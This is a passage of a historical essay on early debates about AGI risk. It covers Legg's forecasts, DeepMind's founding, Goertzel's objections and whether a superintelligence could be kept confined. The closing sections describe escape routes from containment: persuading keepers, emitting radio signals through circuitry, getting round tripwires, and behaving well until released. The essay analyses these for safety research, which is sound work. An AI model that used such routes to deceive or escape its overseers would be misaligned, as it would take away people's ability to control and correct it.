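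Legg argued that people dominate life on Earth because of their intelligence, so a far more intelligent machine would have enormous power, and power "amplifies intention". He saw at least a small chance of such a machine in the foreseeable future. Moral ideas develop slowly, and people argued for centuries about racial and gender equality, so he thought researchers would have too little time to think it through if they waited until the machine seemed close. With careful preparation, though, he thought the same machine might bring "an age of prosperity unlike anything seen before".

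This is a good argument for starting early but a weaker one for expecting disaster, because Legg did not explain how a machine's intentions would come to differ from its makers'. That was Wiener's main worry and the subject of Omohundro's paper the same year. Legg also quoted Good's passage on the intelligence explosion without its proviso about control, which is an odd omission in a chapter about the risk.

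Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation working on safe AI, but noted that none of Yudkowsky's writings had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. The institute's Canadian branch gave Legg a $10,000 prize when he finished his PhD.

### Safe first, or first and fairly safe?

A few months after the thesis, Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed in public about strategy. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Yudkowsky (2008) concluded that his own early plans for building an AI would have killed everyone. He had been comparing himself with rival projects, but even the best project could be fatal. He argued that the only safe rule for him would have been to wait until he knew "positively that the ground is safe".

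Legg replied in the comments. He thought Yudkowsky wanted to solve friendliness first and build an AGI only afterwards. Legg objected that people who work on friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also argued that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so somebody else would build one first.

Yudkowsky answered that making an AGI friendly was the same engineering problem as building one, with the unstable designs ruled out, and not a separate part to add. Legg thought this made things worse, because a small group attempting a harder version of the problem with fewer methods was unlikely to affect the future at all. In the comments on *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he summed up his own position as "maximise the safety of the first powerful AGI". He expected that later ones would probably matter much less.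 He would rather somebody built a machine that would probably kill us than one that almost certainly would.

Legg and Yudkowsky disagreed about whether partial safety is worth anything. Suppose, with invented numbers, that humanity has a 1% chance of survival if a careless team builds AGI first, 20% if a fairly careful team does, and 95% if a perfectionist team does. With our backing, the fairly careful team has a 50% chance of finishing first and the perfectionists have a 2% chance; otherwise a careless team wins. Backing the fairly careful team then gives humanity a 10.5% chance of survival overall, against 2.9% for backing the perfectionists. But if near misses are as deadly as wild ones, the fairly careful team's AGI also leaves only a 1% chance, and the perfectionists become the better bet. Legg assumed that safety comes in degrees, while Yudkowsky thought so few designs were safe that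 getting close would rarely help, and neither had evidence from real AGIs because none existed.

### The Halloween Scenario

On the afternoon of 31 October 2009 Legg gave a talk at Birkbeck College in London to about fifty members and guests of UKH+, a group interested in using technology to enhance human abilities. One of them, David Wood (2009), in *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*, wrote it up two days later. The last of the 43 slides had the title "A vision of the early 2020's: the Halloween Scenario". It made three assumptions:

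1. Desktop computers that perform a petaflop, or 10^15 operations a second, are widely available.
2. Researchers have powerful algorithms that explain and reproduce deep belief networks, a type of many-layered neural network that was then new.
3. Neuroscientists understand fairly well how the brain learns from rewards.

Legg concluded that many research groups would be working on AGI designs modelled on the brain. He also expected that some would get promising results and then gain access to the supercomputers of the day, which would be a thousand times faster than desktops. The problem was that there would still be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

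The hardware assumption was a little optimistic. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a top gaming card released in 2022, performs about 83 trillion operations a second at ordinary 32-bit precision, or a twelfth of a petaflop. It can exceed a petaflop only at much lower precision, which is good enough for neural networks. The supercomputers did arrive on time, with Frontier reaching a thousand petaflops.

Legg was right about the general direction of algorithms but wrong about the details. Many-layered networks came to dominate the field, but deep belief networks fell out of use, and nobody can fully explain how the successful networks work. The third assumption is harder to judge because neuroscientists, who had an outline of the brain's reward system in 2009, know more now but still dispute important parts of it. The assumption also didn't matter much, because the leading systems learned mostly by predicting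 text and owe little to the anatomy of the brain.

Legg's conclusions were more accurate than the assumptions behind them. Many groups did set out to build AGI, and those with promising results got enormous computers, although companies mostly bought their own. The prediction about Friendly AI was also correct. In 2023 Legg told TIME that Google DeepMind was using much the same safety methods as everybody else for its next large model, and that more interesting methods might become necessary a generation or two later.

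Legg gave no probability for the scenario on the slide. The word "nightmare" is Wood's and, as far as his write-up shows, so is the idea that superintelligence "might suddenly come into being" once an almost human-level program got onto a supercomputer. Within a week, a blogger described the talk as a warning of imminent danger. No such sudden jump happened in the early 2020s.

### The 2011 interview

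In a 2009 blog post, Legg argued that safety-minded funders should back several AGI teams. He co-founded DeepMind the following year. In 2011 he answered eight questions for an interview series on the website LessWrong. The introduction did not mention DeepMind and described him as a researcher who had worked with Hutter.

Legg gave a 10% chance of human-level AI by 2018, 50% by 2028 and 90% by 2050, assuming no catastrophe stopped progress.

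Asked how likely human extinction was as a result of badly done AI, Legg said that people would probably die out eventually and that technology would probably play a part. He thought it mattered whether this happened within about a year of human-level AI or within a million years. For the chance of it happening within about a year, his answer was "I don't know. Maybe 5%, maybe 50%," and he did not think anybody had a good estimate. He thought prolonged suffering was unlikely, because a superintelligent machine that decided to get rid of us would do it efficiently.

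Lists of experts' predictions now give 5–50% as Legg's probability of doom, without mentioning that the question he answered assumed the AI was badly done. His answer doesn't make clear whether he accepted that assumption or meant the overall chance. If he accepted it, his overall estimate would have been lower. The range is also so wide that we could learn little about its accuracy from any outcome.

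Legg was asked whether a human-level AGI with a very fast internet connection could make itself massively superhuman within hours, days or five years. He thought it more likely that the people who understood the machine would first scale it up well beyond human level, and that it would then improve itself. That self-improvement "could be very fast, could be impossible", he said, since even the best possible algorithms might gain less and less from extra computing power. Bostrom later called the difficulty of improving a system further its "recalcitrance", and Legg did not know whether this would rise or fall.

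So far people have done the scaling, with growing help from the models. This fits what Legg expected, but his answer was about what would happen after human-level AGI, so it is too early to call it correct.

When asked whether it was important to prove AI friendly before trying to build AGI, Legg described a "chicken and egg" problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how a human-level AI would work, so he asked how they could make it safe. He thought they could usefully study some theoretical questions, but that any abstract analysis would be "very shaky" without a concrete understanding of AGI. One reader objected that learning how AGI works is different from building one, and said researchers could map out a family of designs, check that it was safe, and then experiment only within it.

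Later events support Legg on the first half of this. Much of today's safety work consists of training, testing and inspecting language models, which nobody could have done in 2011. The reader's objection still has some merit, because the laboratories built their systems first and studied them afterwards, and they only partly understand them even now.

Asked how much money the problem needed, Legg answered "much more", but warned that simply adding money might make things worse. He saw the main obstacle as cultural, and predicted that the serious study of AGI risk would stay on the fringe until people expected human-level AI within their lifetimes. His later account supports this view. He told Patel that DeepMind's first safety researcher, hired in about 2013, would only work on safety part-time because he feared that giving up his other research would hurt his career.

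Legg ranked AI first among existential risks, calling it "my number 1 risk for this century". He put an engineered pathogen a close second, although he said he knew little about pathogens. Nothing that has happened since can show whether he ranked them correctly.

Legg said too few people were aware of the danger, but he called awareness a double-edged sword. By the time mainstream researchers began to worry, he said, large companies or governments might "secretly panic" and start an arms race.

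There is now an arms race, as Legg expected, and some mainstream researchers are worried, but their worry does not seem to have started the race in the way he feared. By the time Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most honoured researchers in the field, became alarmed in 2023, companies were already competing hard in public, mainly because the products had started to look valuable.

Asked what milestone would mean that human-level AI was less than five years away, Legg suggested a machine that could learn a really wide range of games from what it sees and carry what it learned in one game over to others. DeepMind soon began work on the first half of this, and taught a program to play seven Atari games from the screen. It trained a separate copy for each game, so nothing carried over. AI systems later gained general ability mainly by learning from text.

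His thesis turned out to be a better guide to how AI developed than the games milestone he picked in 2011. He had suggested testing a machine by having it fill in missing words, and AIXI is built around a very good predictor. When Patel later pointed out that language models train in almost this way, Legg agreed that events had matched his thesis closely.

### The forecast that never moved

On 31 December 2011, Legg wrote on his blog that he was again leaving his forecast unchanged. He described it as a log-normal distribution (a lopsided curve with a long tail of late dates) with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028.

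This differs slightly from the forecast in the interview. A log-normal curve with parameters *m* and *s* peaks at e^(*m* − *s*²) and has a mean of e^(*m* + *s*²/2). Counting from the end of 2011, the peak is 13 years away and the mean is 16, so *s* is about 0.37 and the median is about 15 years away.

| Chance that human-level AI has arrived | Interview, 2011 | Blog curve, December 2011 |
|---|---|---|
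| 10% | 2018 | about 2021 |
| 50% | 2028 | about 2027 |
| 90% | 2050 | about 2036 |

The middle dates nearly agree, but the blog curve gives a long delay a much lower probability. Legg was probably describing the same rough estimate in two ways, so the details of either version shouldn't be given much weight.

The same post predicted an impressive "proto-AGI" within eight years, by the end of 2019. Legg meant a single system with basic vision, sound processing, movement control and language, nearly all of it learned, that could solve a range of simple problems, including new ones. By 2019 researchers had separate programs for each of these abilities, but no system that combined them. The closest match was DeepMind's Gato in 2022, a single network that could caption pictures, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks with a robot arm. The prediction narrowly failed as written, because Gato was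 more than two years late and did not process sound, though some readers have counted it as confirmation. Gato is also weaker evidence of Legg's foresight because his own company built it.

Legg told TIME that he arrived at the 2028 date more than two decades before that interview, and so well before 2011, after reading Ray Kurzweil's *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. In the Patel interview he put this at around 2001 and said he had expected computing power and data to grow exponentially for decades, which would reward anybody who found algorithms that could use them. He thought that during the 2020s it should become possible to train a model on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime, and that big things would start to happen then.

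If Legg reasoned this way in 2001, his reasoning was remarkably good. But he gave this explanation in 2023, when it was clear that scale had worked. The words "once again" in the 2011 post show that he had held the forecast for some time, but not for how long or why. When Patel praised the forecast's accuracy, the predicted date was still five years away.

In 2023 Legg still gave a 50% chance of AGI by 2028, and in January 2026 he gave the same odds for what he called "minimal AGI", as the Observer reported. Keeping the odds at 50% with less time left made the forecast bolder, though he may see it as unchanged. Suppose his 2011 forecast rose evenly from 10% by 2018 to 50% by 2028, which implies a 42% chance of AGI by January 2026. Somebody who kept to that forecast and had seen no AGI by then would give 8 chances in 58, or about 14%, of it arriving by 2028. To stay at 50%, Legg must have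 become much more confident that AGI was close, or have adopted an easier definition of it. Rapid progress is a good reason for more confidence. The definition may also have become a little easier, since "minimal" AGI only has to manage the cognitive tasks that people typically can.

Legg has also become more hopeful about safety. He had expected no practical theory of Friendly AI by the early 2020s, but in 2023 he told TIME that there was a 70% chance of solving the problem by 2028. He argued that later work had already dealt with many of the early difficulties, such as getting machines to understand human values. Patel raised Yudkowsky's old objection that a machine can understand our values without following them. He asked what would make a model follow the ethics we choose, since a model that has read Mao also understands Maoist ethics. Legg answered that people would have to tell it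 which principles to follow and then keep checking its reasoning. This plan depends on people being able to follow the reasoning of a machine more intelligent than they are.

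## Why did people who feared advanced AI set out to build it?

Legg thought somebody would build AGI anyway, so careful people should try to get there first. Hassabis has since said that he wanted to build it slowly, in a laboratory, with the world's best scientists checking every step. Fear was not the only motive, since Hassabis also wanted AGI as a tool for science, and DeepMind's first big investor liked ideas that most people thought were hopeless.

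### From the Singularity Summit to Thiel's living room

Hassabis was a chess prodigy and ran a computer games studio before he studied neuroscience. According to TBPN Digest (2026), which summarised an interview with his biographer Sebastian Mallaby, he met Legg at a lecture on AI safety. In August 2010 they went to San Francisco for the Singularity Institute's annual Summit.

The Summit was a sensible place to look for money. Forbes (2009) reported that the previous year's Summit, in New York, drew more than 800 people, with weekend tickets priced at $498. The speakers included Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, who had already given the institute more than $100,000.

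Hodson (2019), in *DeepMind and Google*, describes a talk at the 2010 Summit in which Hassabis began to say that he would discuss different approaches to building AGI, but stalled before the word "AGI". Hodson suggests that Hassabis had just realised he was stating his ambition out loud. This is a guess about what he was thinking, but a plausible one, because most academic researchers in 2010 found the term embarrassing.

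Accounts differ on how the founders reached Thiel. In *The Infinity Machine*, Mallaby (2026) gives Yudkowsky the main role. According to millicosm's retelling in *Book Review*, Legg introduced Hassabis to Yudkowsky at the Summit, and Yudkowsky introduced them both to Thiel. In *How Peter Thiel's Relationship With Eliezer Yudkowsky Launched the AI Revolution*, Hagey (2025) also credits Yudkowsky with helping to connect them.

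*Ego, fear and money* (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), published in The New York Times, gives a different account. In it, Hassabis walked into a cocktail party at Thiel's San Francisco townhouse, saw a chess board in the living room and realised he was in luck. "I was preparing for that meeting for a year," Hassabis said. In a third account, on the website LittleSis, he met Thiel at the conference itself.

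The first two versions are compatible if Yudkowsky made the introduction at the party, but they credit different people. If Hassabis did prepare for a year, he would probably have met Thiel without Yudkowsky's help. But he was recalling this thirteen years later, after DeepMind had become famous, and the appeal of the story about the chess board may have shaped his memory.

Thiel's early investment in DeepMind was $2.5 million, according to StationLM's *The Last Invention*. Mallaby's explanations for it have little to do with safety. *Book review*, a LessWrong article on the biography, reports that Thiel was comfortable backing DeepMind in 2010 partly because hardly anybody else would. In an interview that Shortform (2026) summarised, Mallaby gave much of the credit to Luke Nosek, a partner at Thiel's venture capital firm, Founders Fund. Nosek pushed for the deal when most people thought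 AI was a dead end, and Thiel encouraged his partners to make such bets. By late 2012 Thiel would not invest more, because DeepMind had become too expensive and, in his view, too mainstream. Musk had a small stake, but the company needed much more money, which is a large part of why it sold to Google.

Yudkowsky's part in this is odd, because two years earlier he had argued against building an AGI before knowing that it was safe, and DeepMind's founders did not claim to know that. Perhaps he thought DeepMind, then a tiny London company, was too far from AGI for that to matter.

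### What the three founders said about safety

*Ego, Fear and Money* says in its subtitle that the people most afraid of AI decided they should be the ones to build it. This describes Legg well, since he was warning about superintelligence before DeepMind existed.

This explanation fits Hassabis less well. His recorded remarks from the Summit are about how to build AGI, and most of his statements about building it safely come from much later. *Book review* quotes Mallaby as writing that Hassabis "was never part of the Singularity crowd". But he did share one of that crowd's assumptions, that AI would be safest as a "singleton", Bostrom's term for a world with a single decision-maker at the top. Here it meant one project that nobody else could rival.

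The evidence about Suleyman is also late, and it points to a different worry. He may have cared a great deal about who controls AI without expecting it to kill everyone. Mallaby describes him as the founder most eager to make Google accept an ethics and safety board. But millicosm took from the biography that he never really believed in a superintelligence that would change life on Earth. He preferred to ask nurses what they needed, and found that they wanted better pagers.

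One of the three founders clearly feared extinction before 2010 and said so in public. The other two agreed to safeguards. That matters more in practice than what they feared, but it is weaker evidence that fear made them start the company.

### Two plans for building it carefully

Legg had set out his plan in the 2009 blog post on funding safe AGI. He thought the Singularity Institute saw AGI as so dangerous that only one centrally coordinated effort, aimed at a provably correct design, had any hope of being safe. In his view, betting on one horse, and a highly constrained one, "spells almost certain failure". He proposed something like a venture capital company for AGI instead:

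1. Back several promising teams.
2. Drop the teams that make no progress and replace them with teams that have new ideas.
3. Develop general ideas about safety in the background.
4. When one team starts to make serious progress, concentrate on making its design as safe as possible.

The plan's great advantage was that it did not require anyone to know which design would work. Nobody knew in 2009, and a funder who backed ten teams was more likely to have some influence over the winning team than a funder who backed one.

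The fourth step is the weak one, because somebody has to notice the serious progress in time and the team has to accept being slowed down. Noticing in time would be hard if self-improvement turned out to be as fast as Legg thought possible. The second step also has a problem, because a team dropped by its funder can take what it has learned to somebody who cares less about safety.

Legg then joined an AGI company himself. Founders Fund came closer to his portfolio, since it backed both that company and a second one, Vicarious, but it left out his programme of safety work. That worried people on LessWrong. *Heading off a near-term AGI arms race* described a scenario in which a $15 million investment in Vicarious led to $450 million of spending on similar projects over ten years. If a third of that went to basic work on AGI, it would fund about 1,500 years of researchers' time, at $100,000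 a year each. The post described this as one of the worst cases. Companies have since spent far more than $450 million on such projects.

Hassabis's plan was nearly the opposite of Legg's, because it needed everyone good to be on the same team. Mallaby writes that Hassabis imagined gathering elite scientists in a secluded research centre to work only on safe superintelligence. It would have been partly like the Manhattan Project and partly like the space station in *Ender's Game*, a science fiction novel he loved. Mallaby says the idea came up in conversation from time to time, so it sounds more like a daydream than company policy.

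Hassabis gave the fullest version in an interview with the journalist Cleo Abram, which Clubic's *Le mea culpa du Prix Nobel de l'IA* dates to early April 2026. According to Financial Express, he said he would have left AI in the lab for longer. He wanted the last stages of building AGI to be "a kind of CERN-like effort", after the European physics laboratory that many countries share, with scientists understanding each step before taking the next. He thought this might take a decade or even two longer. In the meantime, specialised programs such as AlphaFold could have helped find cures for cancer, new materials and new sources of energy.

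He had voiced the same regret a few months before on Google DeepMind's own podcast, according to Infobae's *Demis Hassabis, CEO de Google DeepMind* (2026). He gave both interviews long after ChatGPT had made any such plan unworkable. Other evidence suggests the plan was real, since Mallaby gives a similar account of the secluded centre and DeepMind did demand an oversight committee when it sold itself to Google. But hindsight may have influenced the details, including the extra decade or two.

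### Why Yudkowsky wanted to wait

Yudkowsky had himself once rushed to build advanced AI. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, he explained that he changed his mind in late 2002, when he looked back at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realised what they would have done. He had known for some time that nanotechnology could wipe out humanity. But he had assumed that if people survived until the Singularity, when machines overtake them, it would turn out well, because something so intelligent could not go wrong. Even after he began working on Friendly AI, he did not really believe he could fail.

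Yudkowsky gave two explanations for why people in this position keep going. The first is status. Somebody who says "I'm ready to write code, just give me the funding" gets some credit from other AGI researchers, while somebody who says "I'm not ready" seems to have nothing to offer. Yudkowsky admitted that he had flinched from saying he wasn't ready. The second is that some fears are more vivid than others. An AGI researcher can picture running out of money or reading the headline that a rival has won, but Yudkowsky doubted that the researcher could picture killing six billion people by mistake as vividly. So when somebody argues that a careless project will win if we stop to work on safety, he suspected that they were motivated mostly by the fear of losing.

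This may well be true of many people, and Yudkowsky said it had been true of him. But it doesn't account for Legg, who also had the vivid fear and still wanted a fairly careful team to win.

One reader made a better argument against Legg in the comments. The reader argued that if you plan to wait to launch an AGI until you know it is friendly, leaving out the friendliness only gets you to a different result sooner. The reader agreed that thinking about how to build an AGI might help people learn to make it safe, but wanted that work done only for that purpose. Another reader thought the whole approach was absurd and compared it to spending a lifetime planning the Great American Novel before writing any of it.

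Yudkowsky still wanted somebody to build a Friendly AI. In 2013 he and Muehlhauser discussed the institute's strategy with Holden Karnofsky, who evaluated charities, and two AI researchers, Jacob Steinhardt and Dario Amodei. Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014) records Yudkowsky saying that civilisation did not seem to be handling the problem, so the institute's mission was "just go do it". He had never had much hope of handing some AGI project the results that would make it safe thirty years later, just before it destroyed the world. The builders would need to have worked from the start with a level of concern "way, way beyond" what he saw in AI projects. He did not name DeepMind, then three years old, but the remark probably applied to it too.

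Steinhardt thought that the more technical research people do on safety, the later they can add it to a design. In his view, building it in from the beginning takes less research but much more persuasion, because every serious project has to agree to it early. Amodei doubted that an AI would be dangerous just because it contained a vision system that nobody fully understands, of the sort that Google might build.

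Yudkowsky mostly agreed with Amodei about computer vision. He thought the part of an AI system that only forms beliefs about the world could be fairly opaque. He was much more nervous about opacity in a part that chooses actions, and most nervous about it in a part that changes the system's own code.

Yudkowsky also objected to relying on tests. Suppose a machine passes 1,000 trials and the next trial comes from the same source. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard rule of thumb, puts the chance of failure at (0 + 1) / (1,000 + 2), or 1 in 1,002. Yudkowsky was happy to trust a figure like that, but he argued that a superintelligence acting in the real world is not one more trial from the same source, because it can do things it never had the chance to do in testing. He pointed out that evolution had tested human brains for a very long time before people encountered high-fructose corn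 syrup. Steinhardt replied that people don't go that haywire.

Today's models are opaque throughout, including the parts that choose actions, and people have used them at enormous scale without the kind of disaster Yudkowsky feared. That is evidence for Steinhardt's view that systems which work at all tend to be fairly robust. But none of these models could have overpowered everyone if it had gone wrong, so they have not yet faced the change of circumstances Yudkowsky described. Amodei later became a builder too, as a co-founder of Anthropic.

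### Goertzel and the "Scary Idea"

Ben Goertzel, an American AI researcher, thought that waiting for proof of safety was the dangerous choice. In 2008 the Singularity Institute helped fund the start of OpenCog, his open-source AGI project, and gave him the title of director of research. In October 2010 he published a blog post on the team and money he would need to build AGI quickly (Goertzel, 2010). Many commenters hoped he would fail, and one said that anybody who went ahead without being 100% sure of safety was "committing the Holocaust".

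He answered at the end of the month. Goertzel (2010), in *The Singularity Institute's Scary Idea (and Why I Don't Buy It)*, accepted that AGI might wipe out humanity. What he rejected was the claim that anyone who builds an advanced AGI without a proof of safety is highly likely to end the human race. He complained that he had never seen a clear argument for this, so he put one together himself:

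1. A mind picked at random from all possible minds would probably not care about people.
2. Human values are complex and fragile, so a machine with roughly human values might soon drift away from them.
3. Once an AGI reaches a certain level, a "hard takeoff" is fairly likely, in which it improves itself so fast that nobody can stop it.
4. Unless the design is provably friendly, a hard takeoff will probably produce a machine with no respect for our right to exist.

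Goertzel found the first premise reasonably plausible but agreed less with the others. He thought human values were robust, because they have changed a great deal over history and already take many forms. He thought a hard takeoff was possible, but only from a machine that had already shown the general intelligence of a very clever person, and he expected progress to that level to be gradual. He had no strong opinion on the fourth premise and thought we would learn whether it was true from experiments with early AGIs.

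The first premise is weaker than he allowed, because engineers choose a design and train it, usually on things people have made, rather than picking a mind at random. The question is how far the result can end up from what they intended. He underestimated the second premise, since people's values can vary a lot and still occupy a tiny part of the range of goals a machine could have.

Goertzel also doubted that anyone could prove an AGI safe. A proof about a real machine depends on the laws of physics, which scientists sometimes revise, and on a precise definition of safety, which nobody has. He had sketched a design called GOLEM that he thought might be provably safe, but it needed far too much computing power to build.

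He wanted people to make early AGIs such as artificial toddlers, robot maids and scientists' helpers, study their ethics as well as their intelligence, and develop a theory from what they found. Humanity would then decide together whether to continue, pause, or build an "AGI Nanny" to watch over everyone. He worried more about nasty people using the early machines than about a hard takeoff.

His last argument was that delay kills people too. If AGI would cure diseases, then holding it back over speculative fears meant "killing my grandma". This is a serious point, but its strength depends on the numbers. About 55 million people died each year around 2010, out of a population of 6.9 billion. Suppose, very generously, that AGI would have prevented all of those deaths. A ten-year delay would then lead to 550 million deaths, or 8% of everyone alive. If the delay lowered the chance of extinction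 by more than 8 percentage points, it would save more lives than were lost by waiting, even if we ignore everyone not yet born. So the argument depends on how likely extinction is and how much a delay would help, and Goertzel had said that he could not estimate the odds of a hard takeoff with any confidence. Hassabis's plan would also have reduced the number of deaths during a delay, because specialised programs could have found some of the cures in the meantime.

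Two years later, Muehlhauser and Salamon published the kind of step-by-step argument Goertzel had asked for, though they did not present it as a reply to him. They argued that human-level AI had a substantial chance of arriving before 2100, that far more capable machines would quite likely follow, and that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion could destroy everything we value. The last claim was only about what could happen, and Goertzel already agreed that AGI might wipe us out. They therefore gave good reasons for the part of the Scary Idea he accepted, but weaker ones for the part he rejected.

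Yudkowsky's point about testing is the better reply to Goertzel. Artificial toddlers can teach us a lot about themselves, and some of it will carry over to more capable machines, but nobody knows how much. Goertzel was right that researchers would learn more from real systems than from theory alone. But he also needed humanity to stop at some point and choose the next step together, and that part of his plan has gone badly.

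### Did the careful builders stay ahead?

The builders' argument works only if careful people are in front near the end of development and can slow down at that point. DeepMind was arguably in front for several years, especially when its program AlphaGo beat the best human players of the board game Go. It then lost the lead in chatbots to OpenAI. According to TBPN Digest, Hassabis told Mallaby that the public was far more tolerant of a tool that makes things up than Google had expected.

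He similarly told Abram that DeepMind had systems equivalent to ChatGPT but was too aware of their flaws to see that people would want them. Its researchers had also expected to need another one to three breakthroughs before machines could handle language and abstract ideas so well. DeepMind therefore lost partly because it misjudged its customers and the technology, not simply because it was safe. millicosm adds that Hassabis spread his people across weather forecasting, theorem-proving and other projects while his rivals concentrated on language. Still, waiting until a product is good enough gives competitors time, whatever the reason for waiting.

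The second condition has been met less well. In his July 2026 essay *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, Hassabis wrote that the field was "locked in an extremely intense, multilayered commercial and geopolitical race". He was confident that people could solve the technical problems if they gave themselves enough time, but said they were not doing so. He had told Mallaby that he was succeeding as an inventor of AI and failing as its steward.

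He could not slow down alone because a laboratory that pauses for longer than its lead falls behind. If it is six months ahead and stops for the ten years that Hassabis thought a careful approach might need, it will be behind for nine and a half of them. Legg's portfolio has the same problem unless the funder owns every serious competitor, and Hassabis's single team has it as soon as one good researcher leaves to start another team.

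The singleton idea, that a single project would develop AGI, failed early. Mallaby treats the founding of OpenAI as its end, and leans towards thinking that a race was inevitable. *Book review* questions this, since the biography itself describes rivalries between a few individuals that had nothing to do with China or any other large force. In any case, I don't think DeepMind is solely to blame for the race. Geoffrey Hinton's group in Toronto made the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition without DeepMind, and that would have drawn companies into the field anyway. This supports Legg's belief that somebody was going to build AGI. It also means he needed a way to restrain the others, and a temporary lead did not give him one.

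Hassabis sees some good in how things went. He told Abram that the public now gets models perhaps three to six months behind what the laboratories have, so society can adjust in steps. He also said that nobody fully understands a system until millions of people have tried to break it. If he is right, his secluded laboratory would have had a serious flaw, because it would have learned less about its machines.

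Demis Hassabis's remedy in 2026 was a standards body, led at first by the United States, that would test the most capable models before release. Laboratories would at first share their models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. If the situation became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among all the laboratories. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he said the heads of the other main laboratories broadly agreed, and that he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year.

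When Demis Hassabis handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August, he said that AGI felt close and that he wanted time "to focus on the big picture" (AFP, *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist*, 2026). By October he expected AGI within two to three years, according to 程's *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (2026), a Chinese report on his interview with The Wall Street Journal. At the start of the year, his estimate had been three to five years.

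## Could a superintelligent machine be kept confined?

A laboratory that cannot risk slowing down might hope to build a superintelligence and keep it confined while people check whether it is safe. A program can do harm only by changing something outside the computer it runs on. If that computer has no network connection, no robot arm and no other way to send a signal, the program's goals don't matter. People also control the electricity. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci, writing for IEET, a think tank on emerging technology, thought the easiest answer was to "simply unplug the machines". The science writer Brian Clegg, whose review of Bostrom's book appears in the reading-group post *Superintelligence 13*, thought Bostrom should have said more about cutting the power, if necessary by shutting down the power station.

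This is right about a machine that nobody ever looks at. The trouble starts when somebody wants to use it.

### Somebody has to look inside the box

In October 2009 David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher known for his work on consciousness, presented a plan for a "leakproof singularity". According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a report from the time, the plan had four rules: create the AI in a simulated world, allow no "red pills" (which let people leave a simulated world in the film *The Matrix*), give the AI no outside input, and go slowly. Researchers would watch the AI without letting it see how they reacted.

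Chalmers was less hopeful when he published his paper on the singularity in 2010. He now thought that a perfectly leakproof box was impossible, or at least pointless:

1. A system is useful only if something comes out of it. At the very least, somebody has to observe it.
2. Whatever comes out can influence the people who see it.
3. Those people can open the box, and they have a reason to, because many of the benefits depend on giving the machine access to the world.
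4. So a superintelligence that wants to leave does not need to break anything. It only needs to persuade somebody.

The machine could offer to cure a disease, for example, and point out how many patients will die while its keepers hesitate. If conversation were forbidden, a machine that had read human writing could still work out how its observers think and behave in its simulated world in whatever way would make them release it. Chalmers therefore wanted to stop information from getting in as well as out. Even then, the design of the simulated world would contain clues about its designers.

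The third step of the argument is the strongest, because it moves the weak point from the hardware to the keepers. The fourth step is less certain. Words can influence people, but it does not follow that some message would make any given person open the box. Still, a machine with years to try does not need a perfect message. If its keepers had a 0.1% chance of giving in each day, they would have a 97% chance of giving in within ten years. Yudkowsky's role-play experiments in the early 2000s suggested that even a human can sometimes persuade a keeper to open the box.

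Chalmers still recommended simulated worlds for the early stages, when the machines would be less capable. He suggested running the AI's mind separately from the world it lived in, as video games do. An AI that examined its simulated body would then find no brain and probably conclude that minds are not physical. It would also find it harder to change its own code. If the researchers disliked what they saw, they could slow the simulation down. Chalmers was reluctant to have them switch it off, because if its inhabitants were conscious, that would be a kind of genocide. Pigliucci's easy answer therefore raises a moral problem, although it would still be better than human extinction.

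### Limiting what it can do, or shaping what it wants

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described two ways of controlling such a machine: capability control, which limits what it can do, and motivation selection, which shapes its goals so that it would not do harm even if it could. John Danaher, summarizing the argument for IEET, stresses that Bostrom wanted either kind of control in place before the machine became superintelligent, since afterwards it might be strong enough to stop anyone from adding controls.

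Confinement is a form of capability control. Bostrom thought it was fairly easy, worked with many designs, and was unlikely to cause a disaster that would not have happened anyway. But he doubted that people could think of every way out. A computer with no transmitter might still produce radio waves by moving the electrons in its circuits in particular patterns. A metal cage would block the waves, but only if someone had foreseen the need for one. In one experiment, researchers used an evolutionary search to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal, without the capacitor that engineers would normally use. The search produced a circuit that the researchers at first thought should not work. It used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio aerial to pick up signals from nearby computers.

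People could also limit the machine's messages, even to a single yes or no. Complete isolation would make it useless, and even an isolated machine would reveal something through its power consumption or the traces it left after a shutdown. If it expected people to study those traces, it could malfunction in whatever way would make them most likely to turn it back on.

Bostrom also considered rewarding the machine for obeying. Its designers would make it want a series of secret numbers, which they could destroy at once if it rebelled. The first number would give it 99% of all the satisfaction it could ever have, the second 99% of the remainder, and so on. Suppose rebelling carries at least a 2% risk of losing all the numbers, and obeying carries a risk of less than 1%. Rebelling is then worth at most 0.98 × 1 = 0.98. Obeying is worth more than 0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801 from the first number alone,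 so it is the better choice, though possibly by very little. If the machine thought there was a 3% chance that its operators would break their promise, obeying would be worth at most 0.97, and rebelling could be better. The scheme also requires the designers to give the machine exactly the right desire, so it does not avoid the problem of motivation.

Designers could instead make the machine less intelligent, or set tripwires that shut it down if it does something suspicious. But a machine weak enough to be safe may be too weak to be worth building, and a superintelligence might find a way around any tripwire.

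Bostrom therefore saw capability control as temporary at best. Good behaviour in the box is poor evidence of good motives, since a machine with bad motives would also behave well until somebody released it. *Superintelligence 13* compares boxing to slowing down AI research, because it gives people time but doesn't stop a less careful team from building an unconfined machine. Confinement is worth having if people use that time to learn how to shape a machine's goals, but it can't replace shaping them. Good's "last invention" likewise depended on the machine being docile.

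### Google Maps as a model for AGI

Karnofsky thought there was a way to avoid the whole problem. In June 2010 he wrote on the blog of GiveWell, the charity evaluator he helped run, that AI carried "enormous risks and upsides", but that he did not think the Singularity Institute was a strong choice for donors. On 10 May 2011 he discussed the institute by phone with Tallinn, one of its supporters, while Dario Amodei listened and sometimes joined in. Karnofsky and Tallinn then argued by email until late June. They agreed to publish the exchange as *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011), an unusually full record of what a major donor believed at the time.

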